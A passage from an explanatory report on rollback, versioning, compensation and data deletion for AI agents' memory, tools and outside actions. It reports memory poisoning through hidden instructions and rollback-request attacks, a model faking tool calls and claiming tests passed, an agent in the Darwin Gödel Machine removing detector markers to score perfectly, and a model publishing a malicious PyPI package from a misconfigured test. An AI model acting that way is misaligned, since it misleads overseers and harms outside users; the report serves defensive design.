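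Moving the pointer isn't always enough to complete a rollback, either. Some agents search a separate index of their memories, which ChronoMem updates only after restoring the main store. If that update fails, searches may still return memories from the abandoned versions. A running session may also have those memories in its prompt, so the operator should start a new session after a rollback. In Anthropic's product, developers can attach a memory store only when a session begins, so switching to another store affects only new sessions.

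### How much space the versions take

ChronoMem's snapshots make any version quick to restore, but each snapshot repeats everything already in the memory. If every write adds 1 KB, the snapshot after the nth write takes up n KB. The total for all n snapshots is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 KB.

Saving a full snapshot after each of 10,000 writes would take about 50 GB, although the memory contains only 10 MB. The event log alone would also take 10 MB, but restoring a late version would require replaying thousands of entries. Keeping the log and a snapshot after every hundredth write would take about 0.5 GB, and restoring any version would require replaying at most 99 entries.

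| Number of writes | Event log only | Log and a snapshot every 100 writes | Snapshot after every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MB | 6.5 MB | 0.5 GB |
| 10,000 | 10 MB | 0.5 GB | 50 GB |
| 100,000 | 100 MB | 50 GB | 5 TB |

An agent that makes ten times as many writes needs about a hundred times as much space for snapshots. Replaying 99 short text entries takes very little computing, so occasional snapshots are a better choice for most agents. But the log must contain the text the agent wrote. If an entry contains only the instruction "summarise notes 40 to 60", the software would have to rerun the model, which might produce a different summary.

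Git's method of linking to unchanged files takes even less space. The software stores each note once, and a snapshot is a list of links to notes. At 32 bytes per link, the lists for 10,000 snapshots take 1.6 GB. If the software sorts the notes into 100 folders of up to 100 notes each, a write changes only one folder's list and the list of folders, which together take at most 6.4 KB. All 10,000 versions then fit in less than 75 MB, including the notes, and the software can restore any of them without replaying the log.

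### Restoring one memory or the whole store

ChronoMem restores the whole memory at once, while Anthropic keeps separate versions of each entry. Restoring a single entry is sometimes enough. In an online shopping test, Zhang and colleagues found a stored procedure that led an agent to keep paging through results when it should have bought something. Removing only that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

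But the agent may already have drawn conclusions from a bad entry. The file-handling agent might conclude from the note about the Drafts folder that this customer never keeps important files in folders with similar names, and write a clean-up procedure based on that. If the operator corrects only the original note, the conclusion and the procedure remain. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) identifies summaries, saved results and learned skills as things that can survive the removal of their source.

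*MemCut* (2026) measured how much information survives deletion. In one memory system, questioning the system recovered 85 percent of one type of fact before deletion and between 24 and 53 percent afterwards, depending on how thorough the deletion was.

Restoring the whole store to a version saved before the bad note removes every conclusion the agent drew from that note, but it also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. If the agent writes 50 good notes a day and the operator discovers the problem after 20 days, the rollback discards 1,000 good notes. Neither method brings back files that the agent has already deleted.

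A more precise repair requires a record of where each memory came from. *Stashbird* (2026) records which conversations support each fact. When someone removes a conversation, the software removes only the facts that no remaining conversation supports. It also withdraws affected summaries until it has rewritten them. Suppose conversations 12 and 40 both support the fact that a customer works in Berlin, but only conversation 12 supports the fact that the customer prefers German file names. If the operator removes conversation 12, the agent keeps the fact about Berlin and loses the one about file names.

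This rule can go wrong if the support isn't independent. If the agent mentioned Berlin in conversation 40 only because it remembered conversation 12, and the customer didn't correct it, the software may count the agent's own repetition as further evidence.

The record should also include the version of each source, because a source can change without disappearing. According to *MemShift* (2026), only one memory format, MIF, can record the version of a source document. This field is optional, and MIF has no rule for withdrawing a memory when its source changes. A list of the entries an agent read is also an imperfect record of what it relied on, since the agent may read ten notes and use only two.

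An agent's memories can depend on each other even when no record links them. If a traveller changes destination, for example, an earlier hotel recommendation becomes useless. In *TRACE* (2026), one step searches broadly for possible conflicts like this, and another checks the original evidence before the software withdraws anything. A later conversation about trains wouldn't invalidate the hotel recommendation just because both concern travel. Language models make both judgements, so they can miss connections.

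A version history can also help find the original mistake. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws a map from written directions and saves each change along with the text behind it. In one example, the map puts rooms D and I in the same place. The path to D runs from B through C, while the path to I runs from B through E, G and H. The system traces both paths back to B, where they split, and checks the six connections from there. The mistake is the connection from E to G, which was made long before the conflict appeared. Correcting it fixes the overlap but puts two other rooms in the same place, so even a precise repair needs checking.

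If the operator knows which entry was bad but not what it influenced, they can also restore the last good version and replay the log without that entry. The agent would keep the facts that people told it afterwards, but the model would have to rewrite its later summaries and conclusions, since any of them could depend on the bad entry. This is much quicker than retraining a model without some of its data, but the new summaries might contain new mistakes, so the operator should treat the rebuilt memory as a candidate and test it before use.

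### Keeping an old entry without letting the agent use it

Non-destructive update requires old memories to be kept, but it doesn't require the agent to keep reading them. In an append-only memory, where entries are added but never changed or removed, the agent often does keep reading them. For example, a note that a customer lives in Leeds stays beside a newer note that the customer lives in York, and a search may return either.

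In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when facts change. In their main experiment, a simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each of a series of tasks, and the correct choice changed partway through without warning. They compared append-only memory, memory that overwrote old values, no memory, and TEPA, which moves contradicted entries into an archive that ordinary searches don't reach. The first three rows of the table give the share of tasks done correctly after the change, and the last row gives the share of questions answered correctly.

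| Test | Append-only | Overwriting | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool, simulated | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Choosing a tool, with real files | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Following a user's preferences | 0.14 | – | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Answering questions about stated facts | 0.58 | 0.89 | – | 0.89 |

With append-only memory, the agent did worse than with no memory. Suppose searches return an outdated entry with probability p, and the agent follows it with probability f. The agent then loses about pf in accuracy, and would do better with no memory if pf is greater than the benefit of the entries that are still correct. For example, if p is 0.8 and f is 0.9, the loss is about 0.72.

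Overwriting did just as badly in the tool tests, because the system replaced an entry only when it found a new choice that worked, and the agent kept following the old entry until then. When the new facts were stated outright, overwriting worked as well as TEPA. TEPA matched or beat overwriting while keeping the old entries, which someone could inspect later or make active again if the facts changed back.

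TEPA decides when to retire an entry by counting how often later evidence agrees with it (a) and disagrees with it (d). It estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

(a + 1)/(a + d + 2).

TEPA retires the entry if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, this rule reacts slowly when a well-established fact changes. An entry with 20 agreements would need 49 disagreements before TEPA retired it. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34. If "recent" means the last three results, two failures among them are enough. Most of TEPA's errors came in the short period before it had seen enough failures to retire an entry.

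The results probably overstate how well TEPA works. The agents in the tool and preference tests followed fixed rules and used no language model. The software could also identify which entries were about the same thing, which is much harder with free-form notes. TEPA scored only 0.04 on questions that required combining several facts, and zero on the longest set of single facts. In the preference test, a version that tried out each new entry before activating it did no better overall than an agent with no memory.

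Still, the main lesson should apply more widely. A store that keeps everything needs a rule for retiring entries from use, and the software should record each retirement as a change that someone can undo. Kumiho, a system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), works this way. It never alters old revisions, but uses movable tags to mark which ones are active and leaves the rest out of searches unless someone asks for them. An archive like this isn't suitable for all data, since the law may require an operator to erase some personal data completely.

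### Recovering from poisoned memories

Someone may also plant a bad memory deliberately, which researchers call memory poisoning. Anthropic warns that if an agent processes untrusted text, such as a web page, hidden instructions could cause it to save harmful content that it relies on in later sessions. Anthropic recommends giving agents read-only access to any store they don't need to change. Memory poisoning is also a strong reason to keep earlier versions, because the agent may act on the harmful content long after saving it.

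Agents don't reliably clean up their own memory when asked. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of language model, agent software and memory system. On average, agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3 percent of the cases where it had entered memory, but preserved all the good memories they were meant to keep in only 62.5 percent. They did both in 56.1 percent, with a range from 21 percent for the worst combination to 93 percent for the best.

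Restoring a snapshot from just before the poisoning would have passed both parts of this test, because the snapshot already contained the memories to be kept. In practice, the operator has to find out when the harmful content arrived, and may discover it only after the agent has saved many more useful notes. Anthropic guarantees to keep old versions for 30 days, so if the delay is longer, a clean version may no longer exist.

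Knowing the source of each memory helps here too. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven recovery procedures on a store containing 30 harmful entries. The score rewarded removing these entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the harmful ones from coming back, so wiping the whole store scored zero. The best procedure removed everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64 out of 1. It failed when a harmful instruction was embedded in a useful memory from a trusted source, as did every other automatic procedure that left the rest of the store intact. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

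An automatic defence may also suppress good memories, so it needs a way to restore them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a method that reduces the influence of suspect memories instead of deleting them, so it can gradually restore the ones that prove harmless. On one agent, accuracy was 85 percent with the best recovery setting and 67 percent without recovery, and the attacks succeeded equally often in both cases.

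Ding and colleagues list attacks on rollback among the new risks of lasting memory. If an agent accepts rollback requests in ordinary language, a malicious document could contain a request to return the agent to a time before it learned a security rule. The software should therefore accept rollback requests only from authorised people, and keep the later versions in case someone makes the wrong request.

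## Undoing changes to tools and code, and effects outside the agent

The file-handling agent's harness stops any command that runs for more than 30 seconds. Copying a large folder takes longer than that, so the agent raises the limit to 60. The settings file now contains only the number 60, so, as with the account balance in Fowler's example, the operator needs a record of the old value to undo the change. The record also has to show whether there was a limit at all, because if there wasn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

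A saved copy of the whole harness would contain this information. But as with memory, restoring the whole copy would also remove every later change. If the agent has since built a useful search tool, the operator may want to undo only the new time limit.

Undoing a change is harder when the change does several things. Suppose the agent opens a connection to a logging service, writes the connection's details to a file, and adds a filter that every command must pass through. The filter reads the file and sends a record of each command over the connection. If the operator closes the connection first, the filter is still in place and may block every command because it can't send its records. Undoing the steps in reverse order is safer: the operator removes the filter, then deletes the file, then closes the connection.

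Working backwards also matters when two steps change the same value. If the limit goes from 30 to 60 and then to 90, the records contain the earlier values, 30 and 60. Restoring the latest record first sets the limit to 60 and then back to its original 30. Restoring the oldest first would leave the harness with a limit of 60.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, tested whether a language model could write its own procedures for undoing changes like these. Each proposal contains a change m, a program w that records the relevant details beforehand, and a recovery program u. If s is the state of the harness before the change, then

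recovered state = u(m(s), w(s), R(s)),

where R(s) is a receipt that the change itself produces. The receipt is necessary because a connection gets its identifier only when it opens, so no earlier record could contain it.

The checking software confirms that the recovered state has the same settings, the same file contents and the same filters in the same order as the old one, but it ignores details such as timestamps. Each proposal also lists the parts of the harness that the change affects. The software compares the harness before and after the change and rejects the proposal if the list leaves anything out. It caught all 300 lists that the researchers had deliberately made incomplete, though it can detect effects only in the parts of the harness it tracks.

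### Testing recovery from many starting points

A recovery program that sets the limit to 30 works on this agent but fails on one whose limit was 45. Sah and colleagues therefore tested each program from many starting states. A program had to succeed in all 10 development states, then in at least 19 of 20 ordinary hidden states and at least 19 of 20 unusual ones. The unusual states included unfamiliar settings, an unknown filter at the front of the list, and connections that were already in use.

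The figure of 19 comes from a rough lower limit on the program's true success rate. If p is the share of n trials that succeeded, the rule requires

p − 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) ≥ 0.85.

With n = 20, 19 successes give 0.854 and 18 give 0.769. The formula is crude for so few trials, since under it 20 successes out of 20 would count as proof that the program never fails. But passing on all three sets of states is hard. If the results in different states are independent, a program that works 85 percent of the time has only about a 0.6 percent chance of passing all three. A program that works 95 percent of the time has about a one in three chance, so the test also rejects many fairly good programs.

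Sah and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b write one change for each of 600 tasks. Of these changes, 281 did their job and passed the recovery test, 122 didn't do their job, and 197 did their job but couldn't be reliably undone.

| What the change affected | Helped, recovery passed | Helped, recovery failed | Didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Tools | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Filters | 1 | 75 | 24 |
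| Code that responds to events | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Several of these | 29 | 31 | 40 |

A gate that tested only for improvement could have accepted all 478 useful changes, including the 41 percent that the model couldn't reliably undo. The change in the time-limit example is easy to undo, but for filters, where position matters, the model almost never wrote a recovery program that passed.

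### Missing information and missing operations

The researchers then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each failed recovery program, with feedback from the checking software. The model fixed none of the 197 programs with any of the four kinds of feedback, but fixed six by starting afresh without feedback. With the same kinds of feedback, it had fixed 101 to 117 of 120 recovery programs that the researchers had damaged on purpose, but each of those had a known solution.

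Many of the 197 cases had no solution because the model could use only a basic set of recovery operations. These could restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules for choosing which model handles a request, but they couldn't put a filter back in its old position, restore a file, close a connection or undo several kinds of change in order. Sah and colleagues added operations for these and wrote a separate program, with full access to the starting states, to look for solutions. It found solutions for 48 cases with the basic operations and 191 with the expanded set. The remaining six failed because of flaws in how the program handled filter positions and tool names, so they may be recoverable too.

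In the 48 cases where the basic operations were enough, the researchers suspected that the model lacked information. The feedback had identified the affected part of the harness but not exactly what was still wrong, so they tried a more detailed report that listed the locations, the order of the changes and the differences that remained after recovery.

| Operations and report | Basic operations enough (48) | Richer operations needed (143) | All failures (197) |
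|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations, brief report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic operations, detailed report | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Richer operations, brief report | 38 | 142 | 180 |
| Richer operations, detailed report | 34 | 133 | 167 |

The evidence that the model needed more operations is strong, since a detailed report about a misplaced filter doesn't help if the model can't move the filter. The evidence that it needed more information is less clear, because the richer operations fixed just as many of the first 48 cases with only the brief report. Something about the richer set must have helped even where the basic set was sufficient in principle.

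More detail also made gpt-oss-120b slightly worse once it had the richer operations. It fixed 46 of the 48 harder cases with the detailed report and 47 with the brief one. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, fixed 21 of the same cases with the detailed report and 18 with the brief one. A good set of operations is therefore much less useful to a model that can't combine them well.

Testing from more starting states lets fewer bad recovery programs pass, but it also rejects more good ones. On 300 new tasks, 179 programs passed a test with two development states, and 30 of them failed a test with 100 hidden states. With 20 development states, 105 passed and none of those failed, but the test rejected 47 programs that would have met the standard on the hidden states. An operator should usually prefer the stricter test, since rejecting a good change loses only its benefit, while a faulty recovery program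 may fail during an emergency.

In the repair experiments, the model could revise only the recovery program, not the change itself. An agent could often find a more reversible way to get the same benefit. To copy a large folder, for example, it could request a longer limit for that one command and leave the shared setting at 30. Sah and colleagues suggest looking for such changes but haven't tested this.

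### Saving the old values

The researchers also compared written recovery programs with two kinds of saved copy. In each of 300 tasks, they made one change, then a second, legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Second change in a different part | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole harness | 0 | 0 |
| Restore saved values for the affected part | 300 | 159 |
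| Run the model's recovery program | 243 | 131 |

The full copy failed every time because it also removed the second change. Saving only the values the first change affected worked best. The saved values succeeded on every task where the recovery program did, and they took up less than half the space of the recovery program and its records.

Operators should therefore save the old values whenever they can, and ask the model for a recovery program only when something, such as an open connection, can't be copied. Sah and colleagues designed their method with such cases in mind, but this comparison doesn't show that it works better for them.

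Both methods did much worse when the second change was in the same part of the harness. Suppose the agent adds a logging filter and later a privacy filter. The list of filters saved before the first change contains neither, so restoring it removes the privacy filter too. Storing each filter as a separate entry with its own versions would reduce this problem, but the operator would still need to check that the remaining filters work together.

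### An archive of whole agents

Full copies work well when the operator wants to go back to an earlier agent, or build on it, and doesn't need the later changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent mentioned earlier, relies on them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a process that starts from one simple agent, a Python program built around a language model with fixed weights. The agent can run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

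1. Software that the agents can't modify picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The software tests the new agent on programming problems, with more problems for agents that do well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the software discards it.

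After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One useful change swapped a tool that overwrote whole files for one that replaced a chosen piece of text.

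Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the latest agent that could still edit code. This version made less progress on both benchmarks because one poor change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that a store keeping only improvements would have discarded, because they had scored lower than their own parents.

This is a reason to keep old versions besides being able to roll back. A version that isn't good enough to use may still be a good starting point for new ones, and an operator can store it without giving it access to a customer's files. The experiment doesn't show how many old agents a system needs, though, because it compared keeping every working agent with keeping only one.

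### How the archive exposed cheating

The disabled hallucination detector mentioned earlier comes from another experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the model from making up tool calls. The model would write that it had run a set of tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. The researchers' code put special markers in the log around real tool calls, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a call.

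The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided the fault. Agent 96 reached 1.67 with genuine improvements. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but only by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

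Sakana AI developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits the archive for the quick discovery. Anyone can compare agent 114's code with its parent's and see that the markers are gone. This is good evidence that keeping versions helps people investigate a suspicious result. But someone still had to look, and a short, readable edit is much easier to judge than a rewrite of several thousand lines.

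An archive can also spread a fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers as parents, so an agent whose cheating went unnoticed would probably have more offspring than an honest one. If operators later discover the cheating, they can use the record of parents and offspring to find all the agent's descendants and stop using them as parents.

### Newer self-rewriting agents

Later systems use the archive more fully. Ren and colleagues report that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. This favours an agent that produces good successors over one that only scores well itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the machine scored 56.7 percent on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems.

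*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also uses the archive to diagnose an agent's faults. Suppose an agent fails a task that requires searching, editing and testing. Any of the three could be at fault, but if the agent also fails a task that requires editing and planning, the editing tool is the most likely cause. Comparing the agent with one that passed the same task can narrow the search further. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this approach raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The same agent code scored 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

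These scores don't show which design is best, because the researchers used different models. But Liu and colleagues' method depends on old test records, including records of failures, so an operator who might use it should keep those records along with the code.

*Hyperagents* (2026) also makes the procedure that produces new agents editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could improve its own tools but not the method for choosing parents. Once agents can rewrite how they make later changes, a bad edit could damage every version that follows, so it becomes more important to keep the archive where the agents can't alter it.

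Some self-modifying agents don't work from an archive. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running. Each replacement is an in-place update unless something else saves the earlier code.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose version 8 of the file-handling agent has paid for a year of online storage, emailed a customer's contracts to the wrong address and deleted the originals. Restoring version 7, with its old code, memory and settings, does not refund the payment, retrieve the emailed contracts or recover the deleted files.

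*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the changes it has made to the world. Cutting the context off at an earlier point always rolls it back, but whether the changes to the world can be undone depends on what the agent did.

Rolling back only the context can do further harm. If version 7's memory predates the payment, the agent may see that the customer needs storage and pay again. According to Ding and colleagues, an agent can repeat actions after a restart, or regain permissions it has already used. For example, a manager's approval for one payment might appear unused in the restored memory.

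An operator should therefore keep the record of outside actions and approvals separate from anything a rollback restores, and show that record to the agent before work resumes. ChronoMem aimed to make an agent's memory behave as though nothing later had happened, which would be dangerous here. *L3M* (2026) describes a safer rewind, in which the software restores the files the agent changed and records the rewind in a log without deleting any of the log.

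Ding and colleagues also recommend linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If the note that the Drafts folder contains nothing important is wrong, the operator can then find every deletion that relied on it. Without those links, the operator may have to review everything the agent has done since it saved the note.

### Compensating actions

When an action is irreversible, a second action may make up for some of the harm. Garcia-Molina and Salem applied this idea to databases in 1987. They proposed splitting a job that was too slow to run as a single transaction into short transactions, each with a compensating transaction that undoes its effects. They called the whole sequence a saga.

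For example, the agent might buy a storage plan, move a customer's files there and update the customer's backup schedule. If the last step fails, the agent moves the files back and then cancels the plan. As with the filter and the connection, it undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Compensation rarely restores exactly what was there before. A refund leaves both the charge and the refund on the bank statement, and the seller may keep a fee. Other people may also have acted in the meantime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. If one agent moves $500 into an account and another spends it, the first can't simply take it back.

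Agents should also generally leave the steps they can't undo until everything else has succeeded. Suppose each of the three storage steps independently fails 5 percent of the time, and the agent also emails the customer that the move is complete. If it sends the email first, the message will be false about 14 percent of the time. If it sends the email last, it can compensate for any failed step before the customer hears anything.

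Someone has to choose the compensating action for each operation. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans compensating actions when it sets up a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose each compensating operation and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. For instance, it might refund the wrong customer. For standard tools, a developer can write and test the compensating action once. If the agent builds its own payment tool, the gate could require a tested refund procedure before adopting the tool, much as Sah and colleagues require a recovery program.

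A compensating action also needs its own permission. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats each one as a new protected operation that someone must authorise separately. This is sensible because a refund, for example, is also a payment. If an agent could issue refunds just by reporting that a purchase had gone wrong, an attacker might use this to take money from the company.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

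The agent can't choose the right compensation unless it knows what happened. Suppose it sends a payment request and the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may have made the payment or may never have received the request. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove the outside action failed.

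When an agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, both retrying and requesting a refund can go wrong. If the payment went through, retrying pays twice. If it didn't, the agent requests a refund it isn't owed. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a year, 1 percent of them leave it unsure, and half of those actually went through. Always retrying would lead to about 50 double payments a year.

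One solution is to give each request a unique number that the bank records with the payment. If the same number arrives again, the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. This works only if the bank supports it, because a number saved only in the agent's own log won't stop the bank from paying a repeated request. If the bank doesn't support it, the agent should check the account's transactions before retrying or asking for a refund.

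Replaying an agent's log carries the same risk. If the software resends an earlier payment request instead of reusing the saved reply, it may make a second payment.

### Trying actions where they can still be discarded

It is better to catch a bad action before it reaches the outside world. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets one agent supervise another. For each action, the software records what the supervised agent intends to do and what happens as separate events. The supervisor can create a fork, a separate copy of the agent and its working environment, and let the agent try something there. It then merges the changes into the original if the result is good, or discards the fork and leaves the original unchanged.

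Forks are quick because they share everything the agent hasn't changed. In tests on environments from 42 MB to 5.8 GB, making one took 134 to 143 milliseconds. A full copy of the largest environment would take about 53 seconds. Forking before each of 200 steps would add about 29 seconds, compared with about three hours for full copies. The storage forks need depends on how much the agent writes, not on the size of the environment. If every fork builds on the last, however, the software has to combine older layers once there are about 60.

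A fork can also start from an earlier point in a run. If an operator changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step job, the system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) reuses the saved results of the first 149 steps and runs only the rest. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) cautions that claims of exact replay often hold only if the software reuses the model's saved outputs.

Yu and colleagues had pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents add two features to the same program. Both features worked in 28.8 percent of 479 cases when the agents could only message each other, and in 54.7 percent when Claude Opus 4.7 supervised them. A single Haiku agent that added both features in turn succeeded in 57.2 percent of cases but took about four minutes longer. The supervisor mostly sent advice, so the experiment shows that watching agents closely can help, but it provides little evidence about the value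 of discarding their work.

Restoring a fork's starting point seems reliable, since the files were correct in all 12 tests. Yu and colleagues also used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove some properties of a small model of the system. The proofs don't cover the software that handles files, runs the sandbox or recovers from errors, so an operator should test rollbacks in the actual system too.

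Forking can't undo an email once the agent has sent it. Shepherd can only record such an action, and the supervisor in the experiment checked on the agents every few seconds, so an email could have gone out between checks. The software has to wait for a decision before it carries out this kind of action. *Cordon* (2026) can roll back local changes, but it holds messages and network requests until it has checked the agent's authority and where the information came from. *TClone* (2026) forks a whole desktop, including open applications, and can restrict outside effects until someone approves the result.

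These methods all depend on keeping the test environment closed. *ETAS* (2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported from a cybersecurity test. Claude Mythos 5's instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had given it access to the public internet. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package affected outside users. Discarding the test environment afterwards would not have removed the package from their computers.

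A closed environment also limits what the agent can learn. The agent can practise payments against a simulated bank, but it must send a real request to find out how the real bank will respond. The operator can keep that first request small.

### Which effects anyone can undo

Shepherd classifies actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. The five-plane architecture adds a category for partly compensable actions. The table applies these categories to the file-handling agent.

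| Effect | Category | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed setting or tool, old version saved | Reversible | Restore the old version | Anything the agent did while using the new one |
| Deleted file with a current backup | Reversible | Restore the backup | Delay for anyone who needed the file |
| Payment for storage | Compensable | Request a refund | Fees, or a seller who refuses |
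| Message containing a mistake | Partly compensable | Send a correction | Decisions the reader made before it arrived |
| Another company's model trained on the agent's outputs | Partly compensable | Ask the company to retrain without them | The model's actions in the meantime |
| Confidential contracts sent to a stranger | Irreversible | Ask the stranger to delete them | The stranger's knowledge of the contents |
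| Deleted file with no other copy | Irreversible | Apologise and perhaps pay compensation | The loss of the file |

Whether an action can be undone often depends on what the operator prepared beforehand. A backup makes a deletion reversible, and a sending delay lets the operator cancel an email while it is still in the outbox. Suppose the agent sends 10 faulty emails an hour and the operator notices after four hours. With no delay, 40 faulty emails go out. A one-hour delay reduces this to 30, and a four-hour delay prevents all of them but would be too slow for many kinds of work.

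Operators can't delay everything, so they should decide in advance which irreversible actions an agent may take without asking. The five-plane architecture requires explicit permission for any action that nobody can compensate for. Permission should also depend on the possible damage. Sending a routine reply and sending a customer's contracts are both irreversible, but only the second needs a person's approval every time.

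Outputs that become training data are especially hard to trace. Suppose another company trains its own agent on records of version 8's actions, and that agent learns to delete files without checking their paths. Restoring version 7 doesn't change the other company's agent, and its staff may not know where the behavior came from. If each record includes the number of the version that produced it, version 8's operator can at least tell the company which records to remove before retraining.

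## Changes and versions that should be deleted

Suppose a customer called Alice asks the file-handling agent's operator to erase everything it holds about her. If the operator has kept every version, her address is in the agent's current memory, in every earlier version since she first mentioned it, in the event log, and perhaps in an adapter trained on her sessions. Someone could steal any of these copies, and the operator may have no right to keep them.

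Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to erase a person's data without undue delay if that person asks and one of several grounds applies, such as the organisation no longer needing the data or the person withdrawing consent. There are exceptions, since other laws can require an organisation to keep some records for years. Even if nobody asks, an organisation must delete personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. The strong form of non-destructive update, which keeps old versions permanently, is incompatible with these duties.

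The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, has issued *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines cover ledgers that are very hard to alter, in which each block of entries is mathematically linked to the one before so that any change shows. An agent's event log is usually simpler and under one organisation's control, but it raises much the same problem. According to the guidelines, "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". Organisations have to plan for erasure when they design the system, or they may have to delete the whole chain. They also can't assume it is acceptable to keep personal data for as long as the chain exists. By the same reasoning, an operator could probably justify keeping Alice's old notes for a month in case of a rollback,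 but would find it much harder to justify keeping them forever.

### Destroying the key

The usual technical solution is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. To erase Alice's data, the operator destroys her key, which makes every copy of her entries unreadable, including those in old snapshots and backups. The log stays in order, and other customers' entries remain readable.

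Unlike the rest of the store, the operator has to update the keys in place and make sure no old copy survives. If the nightly backup includes the keys, restoring last week's backup makes Alice's data readable again.

The EDPB warns that encrypted personal data is still personal data, that someone may have copied the key before it was deleted, and that even good encryption won't last forever. It recommends storing the data outside the blockchain and putting only a proof of its existence on the chain. In an event log, this proof could be a hash of the text combined with a long secret value. Anyone with the text and the secret can check that nobody has altered the text. Once the operator deletes both, the log shows only that an entry existed. Without the secret, if Alice's entry were a five-digit door code, an attacker could hash all 100,000 possible codes and see which one matches.

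*EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a note from the law firm Slaughter and May, says the guidelines still don't make clear when encryption or hashing amounts to effective anonymisation. An operator should therefore delete the entries themselves wherever possible and use key destruction mainly for copies that are hard to reach.

### Summaries written from deleted messages

Destroying the key to an encrypted message does not delete a summary the agent wrote from it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted secrets in long conversations and had a language model write memories from them. They then erased the messages containing the secrets and simulated an attacker who had stolen every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of 71 secrets. Giving each message its own key and destroying the keys to the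 erased messages reduced this only to 67.

Their own system, Linera, computes the key for each derived memory from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory:

k = H(k₁, …, kₘ, r),

where k₁ to kₘ are the source keys, r is a secret value for the new memory and H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. If the operator destroys k₁, nobody can compute k, or the key of any later memory written from this one. The operator doesn't even have to find these memories. With Linera, the attacker recovered none of the secrets.

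The drawback is that Linera also erases memories that contain nothing about the secret if the deleted message was in the model's input when it wrote them. If the operator erases a random share p of the messages, a memory written from f messages survives with probability of about (1 − p)^f. For p = 0.01, that is 96 percent with four messages and 27 percent with 130. In the experiments, erasing 1 percent of messages destroyed 73 percent of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 percent when it worked from four messages at a time. The shorter windows also led to better answers, so they seem a good choice even without deletion. The agent can rewrite lost summaries from the remaining messages.

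Linera can't erase a secret that Alice repeated in another message, or one that had already left the system. It also works only if the attacker has no copy of the keys from before the deletion. When Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to a memory system called mem0, they found that mem0's delete function copied the deleted text into a history table used to keep old versions, so the text was still stored.

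A deleted secret can sometimes be recovered without stolen files. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) deleted the original record of a secret but left a summary that copied it word for word. One direct question then recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, and never from agents that hadn't been told it. Even when only the secret's parts survived in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, three models reconstructed it 62 to 99 percent of the time. Removing or rebuilding every dependent summary stopped the recovery, but the software had a complete record of which summaries depended on which messages, and many real agents don't.

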